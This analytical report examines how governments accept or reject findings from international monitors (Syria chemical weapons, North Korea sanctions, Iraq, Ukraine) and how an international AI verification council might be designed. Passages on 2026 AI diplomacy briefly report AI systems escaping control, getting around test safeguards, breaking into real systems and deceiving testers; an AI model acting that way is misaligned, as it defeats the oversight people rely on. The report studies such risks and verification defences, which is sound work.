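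In its first report, the new Investigation and Identification Team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017. The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) calls this the first time OPCW staff had formally charged a member with using chemical weapons. The OPCW's Executive Council voted to condemn Syria, and in 2021 members suspended some of Syria's rights under the convention. By January 2026 the team had issued five reports on seven cases, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* (2026).

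### The UN panel on North Korea

Russia later closed another UN monitoring body in a similar way, this time one that was examining Russia's own conduct. Since 2009 a panel of eight experts had reported to the Security Council on breaches of its sanctions against North Korea. By early 2024 the panel was looking into reports that North Korea was sending weapons to Russia for its war in Ukraine, which would break resolutions that Russia had voted for. On 28 March Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained.

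Russian diplomats said the panel had become a mouthpiece for Western governments, and that sanctions should have an end date. They had argued for an end date for years, so the arms trade may not have been their only motive. Before their mandate ended on 30 April, monitors who had travelled to Ukraine reported that debris from a January strike on Kharkiv came from a North Korean ballistic missile.

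In October 2024 eleven states, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team outside the UN. In its first report, in May 2025, the team described military cooperation between Russia and North Korea and estimated that North Korea had sent Russia as many as nine million artillery and rocket rounds in 2024. By then both governments had acknowledged that North Korean soldiers were fighting for Russia, but not that North Korea was supplying arms.

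The OPCW team and the sanctions team both replaced bodies that Russia had ended by veto. Nearly every state belongs to the OPCW, including Russia and China, whereas the sanctions team consists of the United States and ten of its allies or close partners. The sanctions team can publish without negotiating each sentence with a Russian expert, as the old panel had to, but it gives governments such as Indonesia's or Brazil's the view of only one side.

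### Warnings about Ukraine

From November 2021, American officials told their allies that Russia might invade Ukraine on a large scale, and they gave more detail over the winter. Britain was soon convinced. France and Germany accepted that Russia was massing troops but doubted that it planned a full-scale invasion. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began. General Thierry Burkhard, head of France's armed forces, told Le Monde in March 2022 that the Americans had been right, and that French services had thought conquering Ukraine would bring Russia enormous losses and that it had other options.

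Memories of the Iraq war were part of the reason. France and Germany had opposed it, and at the UN Security Council meeting of 7 March 2003 the German foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, asked why anyone should abandon inspections that were producing results. François Heisbourg, a long-standing adviser to French officials, told the Washington Post in 2022 that those officials didn't regard American intelligence as naturally reliable and thought it open to political manipulation. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, evidently knew about this distrust. When he presented the warning to the Security Council on 17 February 2022, he acknowledged that earlier intelligence had not been borne out, and said he had come to prevent a war, not to start one.

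The mistaken intelligence on Iraq can't fully explain why some governments doubted the warning that Russia would invade Ukraine. Britain had made the same mistake in 2003, with more at stake than France, yet it believed the warning, though it also saw far more of the underlying intelligence. Ukraine had sent troops to Iraq alongside the Americans, but its own government played down the danger in public. President Volodymyr Zelensky had other reasons for caution, such as the risk of panic and a run on the currency.

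Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) suggests another cause. It compares how leaders and intelligence services judged the intentions of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Leaders gave great weight to vivid information, especially their impressions of the people they met, while intelligence services relied more on counting and assessing military forces. After spending more than five hours with Vladimir Putin on 7 February 2022, President Emmanuel Macron said he had an assurance that Russia would not escalate.

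That looks like the behaviour she describes, but in her cases leaders and services tended to see different things. In France they agreed, so Macron was not overruling analysts who expected an invasion. The French services do resemble the services in her cases. They studied Russia's military means, concluded correctly that these were inadequate for conquering Ukraine without heavy losses, and wrongly inferred that Putin would see this too. Trump fits her account of leaders because he preferred his own judgement on Iran in 2025, but he had never met Iran's supreme leader, so his view did not come from the kind of personal impression she stresses.

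### The warning to Moscow

On 7 March 2024 the American embassy in Moscow warned Americans that extremists had "imminent plans" to attack large gatherings in the city, including concerts, and told them to avoid crowds for 48 hours. American officials also warned the Russian government privately. On 19 March Putin dismissed the public warnings as blackmail intended to frighten Russians and destabilise the country. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at the Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow. A branch of Islamic State claimed the attack.

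Putin had a reason to distrust the American warning, since the United States was arming Ukraine. The 48 hours it covered had also passed without an attack, which made it look false. Russian security chiefs later said the warning had been too general to act on, but the Washington Post reported that the Americans had named the concert hall.

Putin's public statements may not reflect what his security services did. On the day of the embassy's warning, the services announced that they had stopped an Islamic State cell from attacking a Moscow synagogue, and they may have thought this was the plot the Americans meant. In 2017 and 2019, Putin thanked Trump by phone for intelligence that prevented attacks in St Petersburg. Relations were poor then too, but those tips arrived privately and accepting them did him no political harm. Accepting the 2024 warning would have meant admitting, in the middle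 of a war, that Russians needed American help to be safe.

### When a biased source persuades

Governments often say they reject a finding because its source is biased. *The Value of Biased Information* (Calvert, 1985) showed that a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one, because a surprising answer from a biased adviser is very informative. In the earlier example, government A would pause AI development only if it put the chance of its rival cheating below 0.25. Suppose A now initially puts that chance at 0.7 and can consult one of two sources.

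- The hawk distrusts the rival. It reports cheating in 95% of cases where the rival cheats and in 60% of cases where it doesn't.
- The neutral source reports cheating in 80% of cases where the rival cheats and in 20% of cases where it doesn't.

If the neutral source clears the rival, A's estimate of the chance that the rival is cheating falls from 0.7 to 0.14/0.38, or about 0.37, and A still races. If the hawk clears the rival, the estimate falls to 0.035/0.155, or about 0.23, and A pauses. An accusation from the hawk raises the estimate only to about 0.79, because A already expected the hawk to accuse the rival.

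*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) applies a related idea to mediators. Suppose a mediator warns one side in a dispute that the other will fight unless it gets concessions. A mediator that cares only about peace has a reason to say this whether or not it's true, so the warning isn't credible. A mediator that favours the side it is advising would rather see that side press for more, so its advice to hold back is believable. On this argument, an AI council whose staff mainly wanted to prevent a race would have trouble convincing a suspicious government that its rival was complying, even if the staff favoured neither country.

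ElBaradei and Blix were arguably in that position in 2003, because American officials could suspect them of wanting to avoid a war. A CIA or Pentagon report clearing Iraq would have been much harder to dismiss. But Powell and Cheney raised different objections. Powell said inspections could not reveal Iraq's intentions, and Cheney said the IAEA was bad at its job. The models also assume that the listener is still deciding what to do. The CIA's memo on Niger should have carried weight under Calvert's argument, because it was a concession by an agency of the accusing government, but it made no difference to the decision to invade.

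Blinken used the same logic in 2022. The American government had wanted a war in 2003 and claimed to have evidence for it, whereas in 2022 it was warning of a war it hoped to avoid. Some sceptics saw a different bias. If they thought Washington wanted to rally Europe against Russia or block the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline, they could see a reason for it to exaggerate the threat.

The models explain the North Korean panel somewhat better. It included a Russian and a Chinese expert, who could weaken the text of its reports. But their presence also made it hard for either government to dismiss any remaining criticism of Russia or China as Western propaganda. The new team of eleven states has no Russian or Chinese member, and people expect Washington and its allies to accuse Russia.

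### What the rejected findings achieved

In 2003 the inspectors' reports gave undecided governments a respectable reason to wait. The United States and Britain needed nine of the Security Council's 15 votes for a resolution setting Iraq a final deadline. Two days after the reports, Powell said it was "not clear yet" whether they had the votes, in Scoop's *Interview on NBC's Meet the Press With Tim Russert* (2003). The two governments eventually withdrew the draft without a vote. The reports were not the only cause, since France had threatened a veto and millions of people had marched against the war. The reports did not prevent the war, but the invading governments had to act without the Council's approval and have had to defend the invasion's legality ever since.

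The votes on Syria show how one finding affected governments without a strong stake. Kazakhstan abstained on extending the investigation in October 2017, before the Khan Shaykhun report, but voted for the extension in November, saying that reading the report had made it more convinced the team should continue. Egypt voted yes in October but abstained on 16 November, explaining that the new American draft tied the extension to the report's contents. Egypt was willing to keep the investigators without endorsing their new findings, and a day later it joined Kazakhstan in voting for the Japanese draft, which offered 30 more days.

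Denial also had a downside for Russia, which had to cast three public vetoes in under four weeks. UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons* counted the second as the tenth time Russia had blocked Council action on Syria. Russia still did not abandon Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. The OPCW's findings had more effect on European governments, which imposed sanctions on officials and scientists in the chemical programme. After the team's report of January 2026, on a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita in 2016, the EU said it was ready to consider more sanctions, according to The Brussels Times' *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks* (2026).

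The findings on Syria became most useful after Assad fell in December 2024. In a 2018 decision, OPCW members had reasoned that if Syria was still using sarin, it could not have declared and destroyed all its chemical weapons. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) describes how OPCW experts, working with the new Syrian authorities, found a store of undeclared munitions in May 2026. Syria's mission to the OPCW said the store included 54 bombs of the type dropped on Ltamenah in 2017, and that police had arrested 18 people connected with the chemical weapons programme, according to SANA, the Syrian state news agency. The new government has a strong motive to blame the old one, so its identification of the bombs needs independent confirmation. But OPCW staff saw the munitions themselves, and in August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs.

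Courts may use the evidence next. The 2018 decision required OPCW staff to preserve what they collected and pass it to UN investigators. By November 2026, Syria had given the OPCW more than 100,000 pages of the old programme's records, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. But a finding that a government's forces used sarin is not enough to convict any particular officer. Abdulghany (2026), in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, urges Syrian prosecutors not to charge a detainee with chemical attacks unless they can identify a specific incident and evidence.

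None of this would have happened so soon if Assad had won the war, because his enemies' army opened the archives. The investigators' work kept the evidence usable.

### Acceptance that nobody sees

All these cases are famous because somebody objected. When a government believes a finding and quietly adjusts its plans, journalists and historians have little to write about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments accept 90 findings out of 100 and reject 10. If one in ten acceptances and nine in ten rejections become public, outsiders will know of nine of each, and it will look as if governments reject half of what they receive. The true rate of rejection could be higher or lower than 10%.

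The missing cases are probably not a random sample, either. Governments are likely to accept findings quietly when the matter is small or the finding agrees with what they already thought, so counting every acceptance would overstate their willingness to accept damaging findings. Cases in which a government quietly accepted a damaging finding would be more informative, but these can take a long time to become public. The CIA wrote a memo in 2003 accepting that the Niger documents were fakes, but did not release it until 2019.

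## How have governments responded so far to shared information about AI?

No international AI body has yet had to judge whether a government kept its promises, so no government has been in a position to reject such a finding, as Russia did with the findings on Syria. Governments have instead responded to scientific reviews, proposals for new institutions, and an American and Chinese plan to exchange news of incidents. These responses are fairly good evidence of what governments will receive and endorse, but they reveal little about what governments believe.

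### Scientific reviews

The International AI Safety Report began with a summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and about 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate experts to advise its writers. The report reviews published research on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. It does not recommend policies or examine any government's conduct.

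Britain, China and the EU backed the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. The United States had backed the first edition a year earlier but did not back the second, as the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, confirmed to Time magazine. According to Time, American officials commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version.

The United States may have refused to back the report for reasons unrelated to its contents. A month earlier, President Trump had ordered the country to leave 66 international organisations, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. China's support is also weak evidence of what it thought of the contents, because backing the report didn't commit it to anything.

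The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 without a vote, and limited its work to non-military uses. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. China and many American allies voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

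The panel had not yet published anything, so the United States was objecting to the UN's role rather than to a finding. Two of the panel's 40 experts are American and two are Chinese, so the United States could not complain that Americans were excluded. American officials can also read the panel's work, because it is public.

The panel released its first thematic brief, on loss of control, on 21 September 2026. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* reports that António Guterres welcomed the brief and encouraged outside experts, including those at frontier laboratories and safety institutes, to engage with the panel. The panel needs their help because it relies on existing research and has no right to inspect a company's logs.

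On the day the brief appeared, more than 20 leaders issued a statement that shared the panel's concern about incidents like the OpenAI escape. The statement described AI systems getting around test safeguards and breaking into real systems. The leaders were more likely reacting to AI companies' disclosures than to the brief, since they must have settled their text before the brief came out. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents of this kind themselves.

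### The Call for Control

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched that statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. In the text published by the President of Finland, the leaders ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to share reports of serious safety incidents and to make sure every region has access to "trusted evaluation". They also ask UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

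This is the closest any group of governments has come to endorsing something like the council, but the wording is open to interpretation. An institution could "enable" verification by sending its own inspectors into data centres, or merely by publishing methods for national regulators to use. The signatories do not specify whether it would check companies or governments, or what the capability thresholds would be. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that governments would have to negotiate these details later.

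Counts of the signatories vary. The first list has 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries. Another country may have joined, since the list stayed open, or Finland may have been counted twice. The Straits Times called Singapore the only Asian country involved, although Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates were also on the list. It also counted the European Union as a signatory, but only eight of the EU's 27 member governments had signed.

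The other signatories included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, South Africa and Türkiye. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India and Brazil were not on the first list. Most signatories gave up little by signing, because few of them have a company that an inspectorate for frontier AI would need to visit.

### The Paris call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) gives the French presidency's list of participants, which includes the American Treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain and Japan. The meeting ended with a declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security.

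Government websites give different lists of who signed the Paris declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also names ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society organisations. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one of the companies, Sakana AI of Japan.

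The three extra governments may have signed late, since the Canadian page described the list as open and still being updated. But the nine governments on the Dutch list are exactly those whose leaders took part in the meeting, so the list may have been copied from a list of participants. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also counts Japan as an endorser. Neither government list includes the United States or China, and BetaKit reports that Google and Meta did not sign.

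In the Dutch version and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version of that sentence leaves out an important word, "verification". Canada seems to have posted its text about an hour before France did, so verification may have been a late addition. No version commits a government to letting another country's experts check anything.

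What the signatories promised to share varies in firmness.

| Information | Who would provide it | How firm the promise is |
|---|---|---|
| A model's capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | They "commit to disclose" these |
| Access for independent evaluators | Developers | Only where appropriate and proportionate, and in line with existing practice |
| Results of evaluations | All signatories | They "agree to publish" the non-sensitive findings in a standard format |
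| Serious cyber and AI control incidents | Companies and governments | They "recognize the value" of stronger reporting arrangements |
| Warnings from whistleblowers | Employees and others | Governments commit to secure, confidential channels |

The promise on incidents is weaker than some press reports suggested. The signatories say they are committed to early warning systems in general, but they set no deadline for warnings and agree only to explore whether a new mechanism would help. Developers promised to be able to shut down systems "during training and internal use", but their promise of disclosure does not include those words, so a developer could withhold information about an unreleased model without clearly breaking that promise. The declaration also does not settle who decides which findings are sensitive. If the evaluator or the developer decides, the most useful results could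 stay private.

Macron claimed to have obtained commitments "from everyone", in a post translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*, but at least one participant, the American Treasury secretary, did not commit his government. The French presidency also said the declaration was the first to combine companies' commitments in support of a coordinated international response. That claim needs some qualification, because 16 companies, including Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, had made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. No Chinese company appears on either list from Paris.

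Critics of the Paris Call mostly objected to its lack of enforcement. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, thought the call lacked enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no complaint about the contents but that voluntary standards had not worked before. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI*, the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. These criticisms are fair for a safety agreement but matter somewhat less for sharing information, since a common format for test results would help governments compare models even if some companies stayed out. Governments would still need a way to check whether the companies that signed had left anything out.

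### The American and Chinese channel

The United States and China, which stayed out of both texts, have been talking to each other. The Straits Times reports that on 20 September, a few days before Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping, senior officials from both countries pledged further talks on AI safety. After the summit, the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the channel for incident alerts that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed. In its statement the next day, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

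Each side may use a different name because it has a different purpose. An American official who talks about "superintelligence" could mean preventing a catastrophe from the most powerful systems, while "AI" could cover almost anything, including export controls. If each side arrived with its own agenda, they could meet regularly without exchanging much information about incidents.

For the channel to produce useful warnings, the two governments would need to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and whether the recipient may tell other countries. They might both want to hear about an AI system that was attacking foreign networks. Agreeing to report a system that deceived its testers but never left the laboratory would be harder, because the report would reveal something about an unreleased model. The United States and the Soviet Union had a simpler task in their 1971 agreement,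 because it covered events that would be hard to overlook. Each promised to tell the other immediately about an accidental or unauthorised explosion of one of its nuclear weapons if it might lead to nuclear war.

A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart. The Pentagon said China declined. Lee and Hedlin doubt whether either government hears about incidents in its own country, and a better connection would not solve that problem.

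Even a working channel would provide less than the council could, because the government responsible would choose what to report and nobody would check its account. The two rivals may have found this arrangement acceptable because neither has to admit inspectors or endorse the other's version of events.

### How the governments explain themselves

On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council a year earlier that Washington rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". The administration believes international bureaucracies would slow a technology in which America leads and from which it expects great benefits.

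David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, adds that nobody could verify China's commitments. If he's right, a limit on AI development would hold back the United States while China ignored it. This is a serious objection to an unverified agreement, but less obviously one to a body that might do the verifying, unless verification is technically impossible. Trump does not seem to oppose international verification in principle, since in September 2025 he promised the General Assembly "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" for the ban on biological weapons.

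Chinese leaders have been much friendlier to international institutions. In October 2023 China's government said it supported talks within the UN framework "to establish an international institution to govern AI". In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in Shanghai. Chinese officials say that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and object to exclusive groups and technological barriers, by which they largely mean American export controls.

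China discloses rather little about its own developers. Its regulators assess public chatbots before release and publish the names of the approved services, but not the assessments. Many Chinese models have open weights, so outsiders can examine them, but only after release. The American government is not very open either, now that CAISI has stopped publishing.

Middle powers talk more about needing information they can trust. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed the Call because AI risks cross borders, so safeguards will need international cooperation. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board, according to Karadeglija. In October he said Canada would not let the future of AI be decided "by those we don't know or by whom we don't trust". He has also urged the United States and China to work with Canada and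 France on regulation, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*.

Governments want different things. At the Paris meeting, according to Libnanews, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi of Japan wanted countries to share more of their work on assessing risks, but stressed that they could monitor models in different ways. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and wanted to raise AI in the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. Japan and Britain already have testing institutes, so Kenya and Moldova would probably benefit more from a body that did the testing for them. That may be why the Call insists on access for all regions.

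### Why are the United States and China missing?

One explanation is that both governments have good intelligence services, so they would learn less from a council than others would. They might also fear that it would constrain them, or distrust the people who would run it. What the two governments accepted and refused is some evidence of which explanation is more likely.

| Text or body | What supporters accepted | United States | China |
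|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Report, February 2026 | A review of published research | Declined to back it | Backed it |
| UN panel, February 2026 | Experts to write such reviews | Voted against | Voted in favour |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Voluntary principles | Endorsed it | Endorsed it |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Exploring an institution that could enable verification | Not on the first list | Not on the first list |
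| US-Chinese talks, September 2026 | Further talks, and alerts in the American account | Agreed | Agreed |
| Paris call, November 2026 | Common evaluation and better incident reporting | Took part, did not sign | Did not sign |

Strong intelligence services explain little of this. A government that already knew enough could ignore a scientific panel, but it would have no reason to vote against one. Britain and France also have strong services and were not among the Call's first signatories, but France then organised the Paris call, in which the signatories praised it. Australia and Canada signed the Call even though they share a great deal of intelligence with the United States. Bessent's proposal also suggests that Washington thinks its intelligence services might miss something about AI incidents in China.

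Fear of constraint fits the American record better. The administration endorsed the voluntary principles in New Delhi and agreed to talks with China, but refused the texts that gave a role to the UN or pointed towards a new institution. The AI Safety Report is harder to explain this way, because it constrains nobody. American officials may have worried that governments would later use its conclusions to justify rules. Or they may simply have been applying a general policy of avoiding international bodies, which had little to do with AI.

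China's absence is harder to explain. It asked for a UN institution in 2023, which a government that feared any constraint probably wouldn't have done, though it may have expected more influence over that institution than over one designed by Finland and Norway. The Call also demands access for independent evaluators, which Chinese officials might dislike in practice. Or they may have preferred to promote their own proposed organisation in Shanghai. The published text of the Call gives no reason for anyone's absence and doesn't reveal whether Stubb and Støre asked China to sign.

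Distrust clearly matters to Sacks, and China has reason to distrust evaluations by American institutes. But the United States and China still agreed to talk, even though they distrust each other more than they distrust Norway. Distrust may affect the form of cooperation more than whether it happens. The two governments chose direct talks, where each controls what it reveals, over a body that would pass information to many governments.

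The absence of the United States and China from the Call may need less explanation than it usually gets. Of the UN's 193 members, 173 were also missing from the first list, and neither Trump nor Xi had much reason to sign another government's statement three days before they were due to meet. The two countries' refusal to join the Paris call is a little more informative, especially for the United States, which did not sign even though its Treasury secretary took part in the Paris meeting.

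### From endorsement to action

For governments that did sign, spending may be a better guide to their priorities than signatures. Canada's AI minister cited a $150 million investment in Bengio's work on safer AI as evidence of leadership. Carney's government also announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a Canadian developer that signed the Paris call. A country can reasonably want both an AI industry and safer AI, but the Canadian government now has a financial interest in a company whose models independent evaluators may have to criticise.

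Some governments are also arranging to share information in smaller groups. On 12 November, three days after the Paris meeting, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore having their AI bodies exchange knowledge about what advanced systems can do and what risks they pose. The agreement, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, also covers military AI, so this exchange depends on an existing alliance. Norway had helped launch the Call for a worldwide institution only seven weeks earlier. It evidently sees no conflict between the two efforts, though exchanging information with Britain does not require Norway to trust China.

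Canada and France have gone further towards sharing secrets. In June, *Prime Minister Carney deepens partnership with France* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced an agreement that will make it easier for the two governments to exchange classified information, including information about AI, once it is in force. If France used it to warn Canada about a foreign AI project, and Canada believed the warning and changed its defence plans, both governments would probably keep the exchange secret, and outsiders would still see only their signatures on the Paris call.

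## How could the council be designed so that its findings are used?

None of the texts governments signed in 2026 specifies who would check a developer's report or what would happen if the report proved false, so the founders of a council would have to decide both. They could not force a government to accept a finding, but they could leave it with fewer defensible reasons to reject one.

### Evidence that members can check themselves

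A government will find it harder to dismiss a result that its own experts have reproduced. In a paper that the Safe AI Forum published in November, American, Chinese and European researchers looked for ways to produce such results. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) ask in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* how to turn general goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. One such claim, from Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, is that the model running on certain chips has passed certain tests. Amodo builds verification tools, so it has an interest in governments wanting them.

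Shih and colleagues discuss three kinds of verification and say that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Broadly, oversight-based verification depends on people with access to a developer, proof-based verification on evidence that a computer can check, and infrastructure-based verification on the chips, cables and buildings that AI needs.

A council would need new legal rights in both China and the United States to watch models throughout training. Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, but no outside evaluator has a continuing right to watch a model in training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that frontier laboratories have such evaluators, with the same access as an employee, but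 American law doesn't require this.

Proof-based methods could reveal less private information. Lawfare describes techniques that let a developer run an agreed program on private data and share the result, with evidence that the right program ran on the right data. A developer could then prove a secret model's test score without handing over the model. Some recent chips already support a limited form of this, called confidential computing. The idea also has support in China, where Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a research centre at Tsinghua University, favours cryptographic proofs and tests that third parties can repeat. But even a perfect proof of a test score is only as useful as the test, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, still describes measuring the abilities of frontier models as a difficult problem.

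The simplest infrastructure check shows where a chip is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be at most 200 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because a busy network also causes delays. The paper is about American export controls, but it suggests that using such methods for those controls would test them for later international agreements.

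Finding out what a chip is doing is harder, because an inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on LessWrong, proposes recording a hash of every file that leaves the data centre. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The operator keeps the original inputs on site and can see that only fingerprints go to the verifier. The verifier then picks outputs to audit, thousands of times a day. If the operator had lied about one output in a thousand and the verifier picked 3,000 at random, the chance of picking at least one false output would be 1 − 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 95%.

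Recording an AI cluster's traffic works only if all of it passes through the recording device and both sides trust that device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a device that would not need a processor both sides trust.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines such methods into six layers, each of which could verify compliance on its own if fully developed. It covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

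| Layer | What it would provide | Readiness in 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of each chip's work | Needs research | A rival may not trust the chip's suppliers |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, to compare with declared work | Needs research | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | An estimate of total computing, to compare with the declared total | Needs research | The analysis probably needs separate, trusted computers |
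| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Ready | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that may contradict one another | Needs little preparation | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies, intrusions and intercepted signals | Already in use | Other states can't easily check it |

Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent, but a government could weaken three of them at once by confining the project to a few loyal engineers. Those three, whistleblowers, interviews and spies, are the ones that could work soonest. If each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, and their failures were unrelated, together they would expose it 87.5% of the time. If each chance fell to 20%, the combined chance would be 49%. Power meters don't depend on anyone's loyalty, which is a good reason to fund research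 on them.

### National intelligence alongside the council

The United States and China would probably keep watching each other whatever the council reported. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that provides for this. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence because it expects superintelligence to cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the usual threshold for extra scrutiny.

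An Executive Council would govern the treaty by consensus, with only the United States and China as members at first. A technical body would collect declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, and would pass everything it received or produced to both governments unfiltered. Each government could repeat the analysis and compare it with its own intelligence, so neither would need to trust the technical body's judgement.

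Unfiltered sharing could expose intelligence sources, however. If Washington told the technical body about a hidden Chinese data centre, the body would have to tell Beijing, and Chinese investigators could start looking for the source. Scher and colleagues want intelligence services to trust the body with their secrets, and their draft protects whistleblowers' identities, but the sharing rule makes no exception for either. A workable version would need to keep members' intelligence separate and confidential, as the IAEA does.

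Other members would get much less information. They could ask for inspections and might receive summaries of tests on other countries' models. The Executive Council could also invite selected members to its discussions and show them sensitive material, but they would have no right to see it. Their main benefits would be permission to keep using AI chips under supervision and some assurance that nobody was building superintelligence.

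Other governments might also learn something from whether the United States and China agreed. If both examined the same data and concluded that a third country was cheating, Brazil could take that seriously, because the two rivals rarely support each other's claims. But if they accused each other, Brazil would know no more than it did before.

One remedy is to give a few other governments the same data. Britain would be a useful choice, since it has a well-funded testing institute and little frontier industry to protect. Lee and Hedlin cite a Stanford count of 59 notable models from American developers in 2025 and one from British developers. Beijing would presumably want a country less close to Washington to have the data too. IFP, the Institute for Progress in Washington, recommends that countries with AI institutes develop verification techniques together, which would help more of them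 interpret the data.

### Joint teams or neutral staff

The draft treaty would also require American and Chinese inspectors at the site to give written approval before a training run of between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations could begin, and either country's inspectors could refuse. For a surprise visit to a suspected site, the inspected state and the state that asked for the visit would both have to approve the inspectors.

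A joint report of a violation benefits from the effect Calvert described, because one of its signers would rather not report one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a Chinese data centre has broken the rules. An American inspector would report a violation 95% of the time if there was one and 30% of the time if there wasn't, so their signature raises the estimate to 0.95/1.25, or 76%. A Chinese inspector would report a violation only 30% of the time if there was one, but just 1% of the time if there wasn't, so their signature raises the estimate to 0.30/0.31, or about 97%.

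The Chinese inspector on a joint team would refuse to sign findings of real violations 70% of the time, so a council that required both inspectors' signatures would report fewer than a third of those violations. Joint teams therefore work better if each inspector can report separately. But inspectors who answer to their governments might also spy for them, a danger UNMOVIC tried to reduce by employing most of its staff itself.

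Neutral employees could reach a finding without waiting for two governments to agree. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that IAEA inspectors already work in China alongside two Chinese agencies, and considers this a possible precedent for AI. China is an easy case, though, because it is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and chooses which civilian facilities to offer for inspection.

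The council may also struggle to find enough qualified people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, and most of those companies are American or Chinese. An inspector from a third country, such as Uruguay, would have less reason to favour either side but might have trained at an American company such as OpenAI. The council could employ a neutral team leader and let the United States and China send specialists, each free to record a separate opinion. This would bring in the expertise, but the specialists could also spy for their governments.

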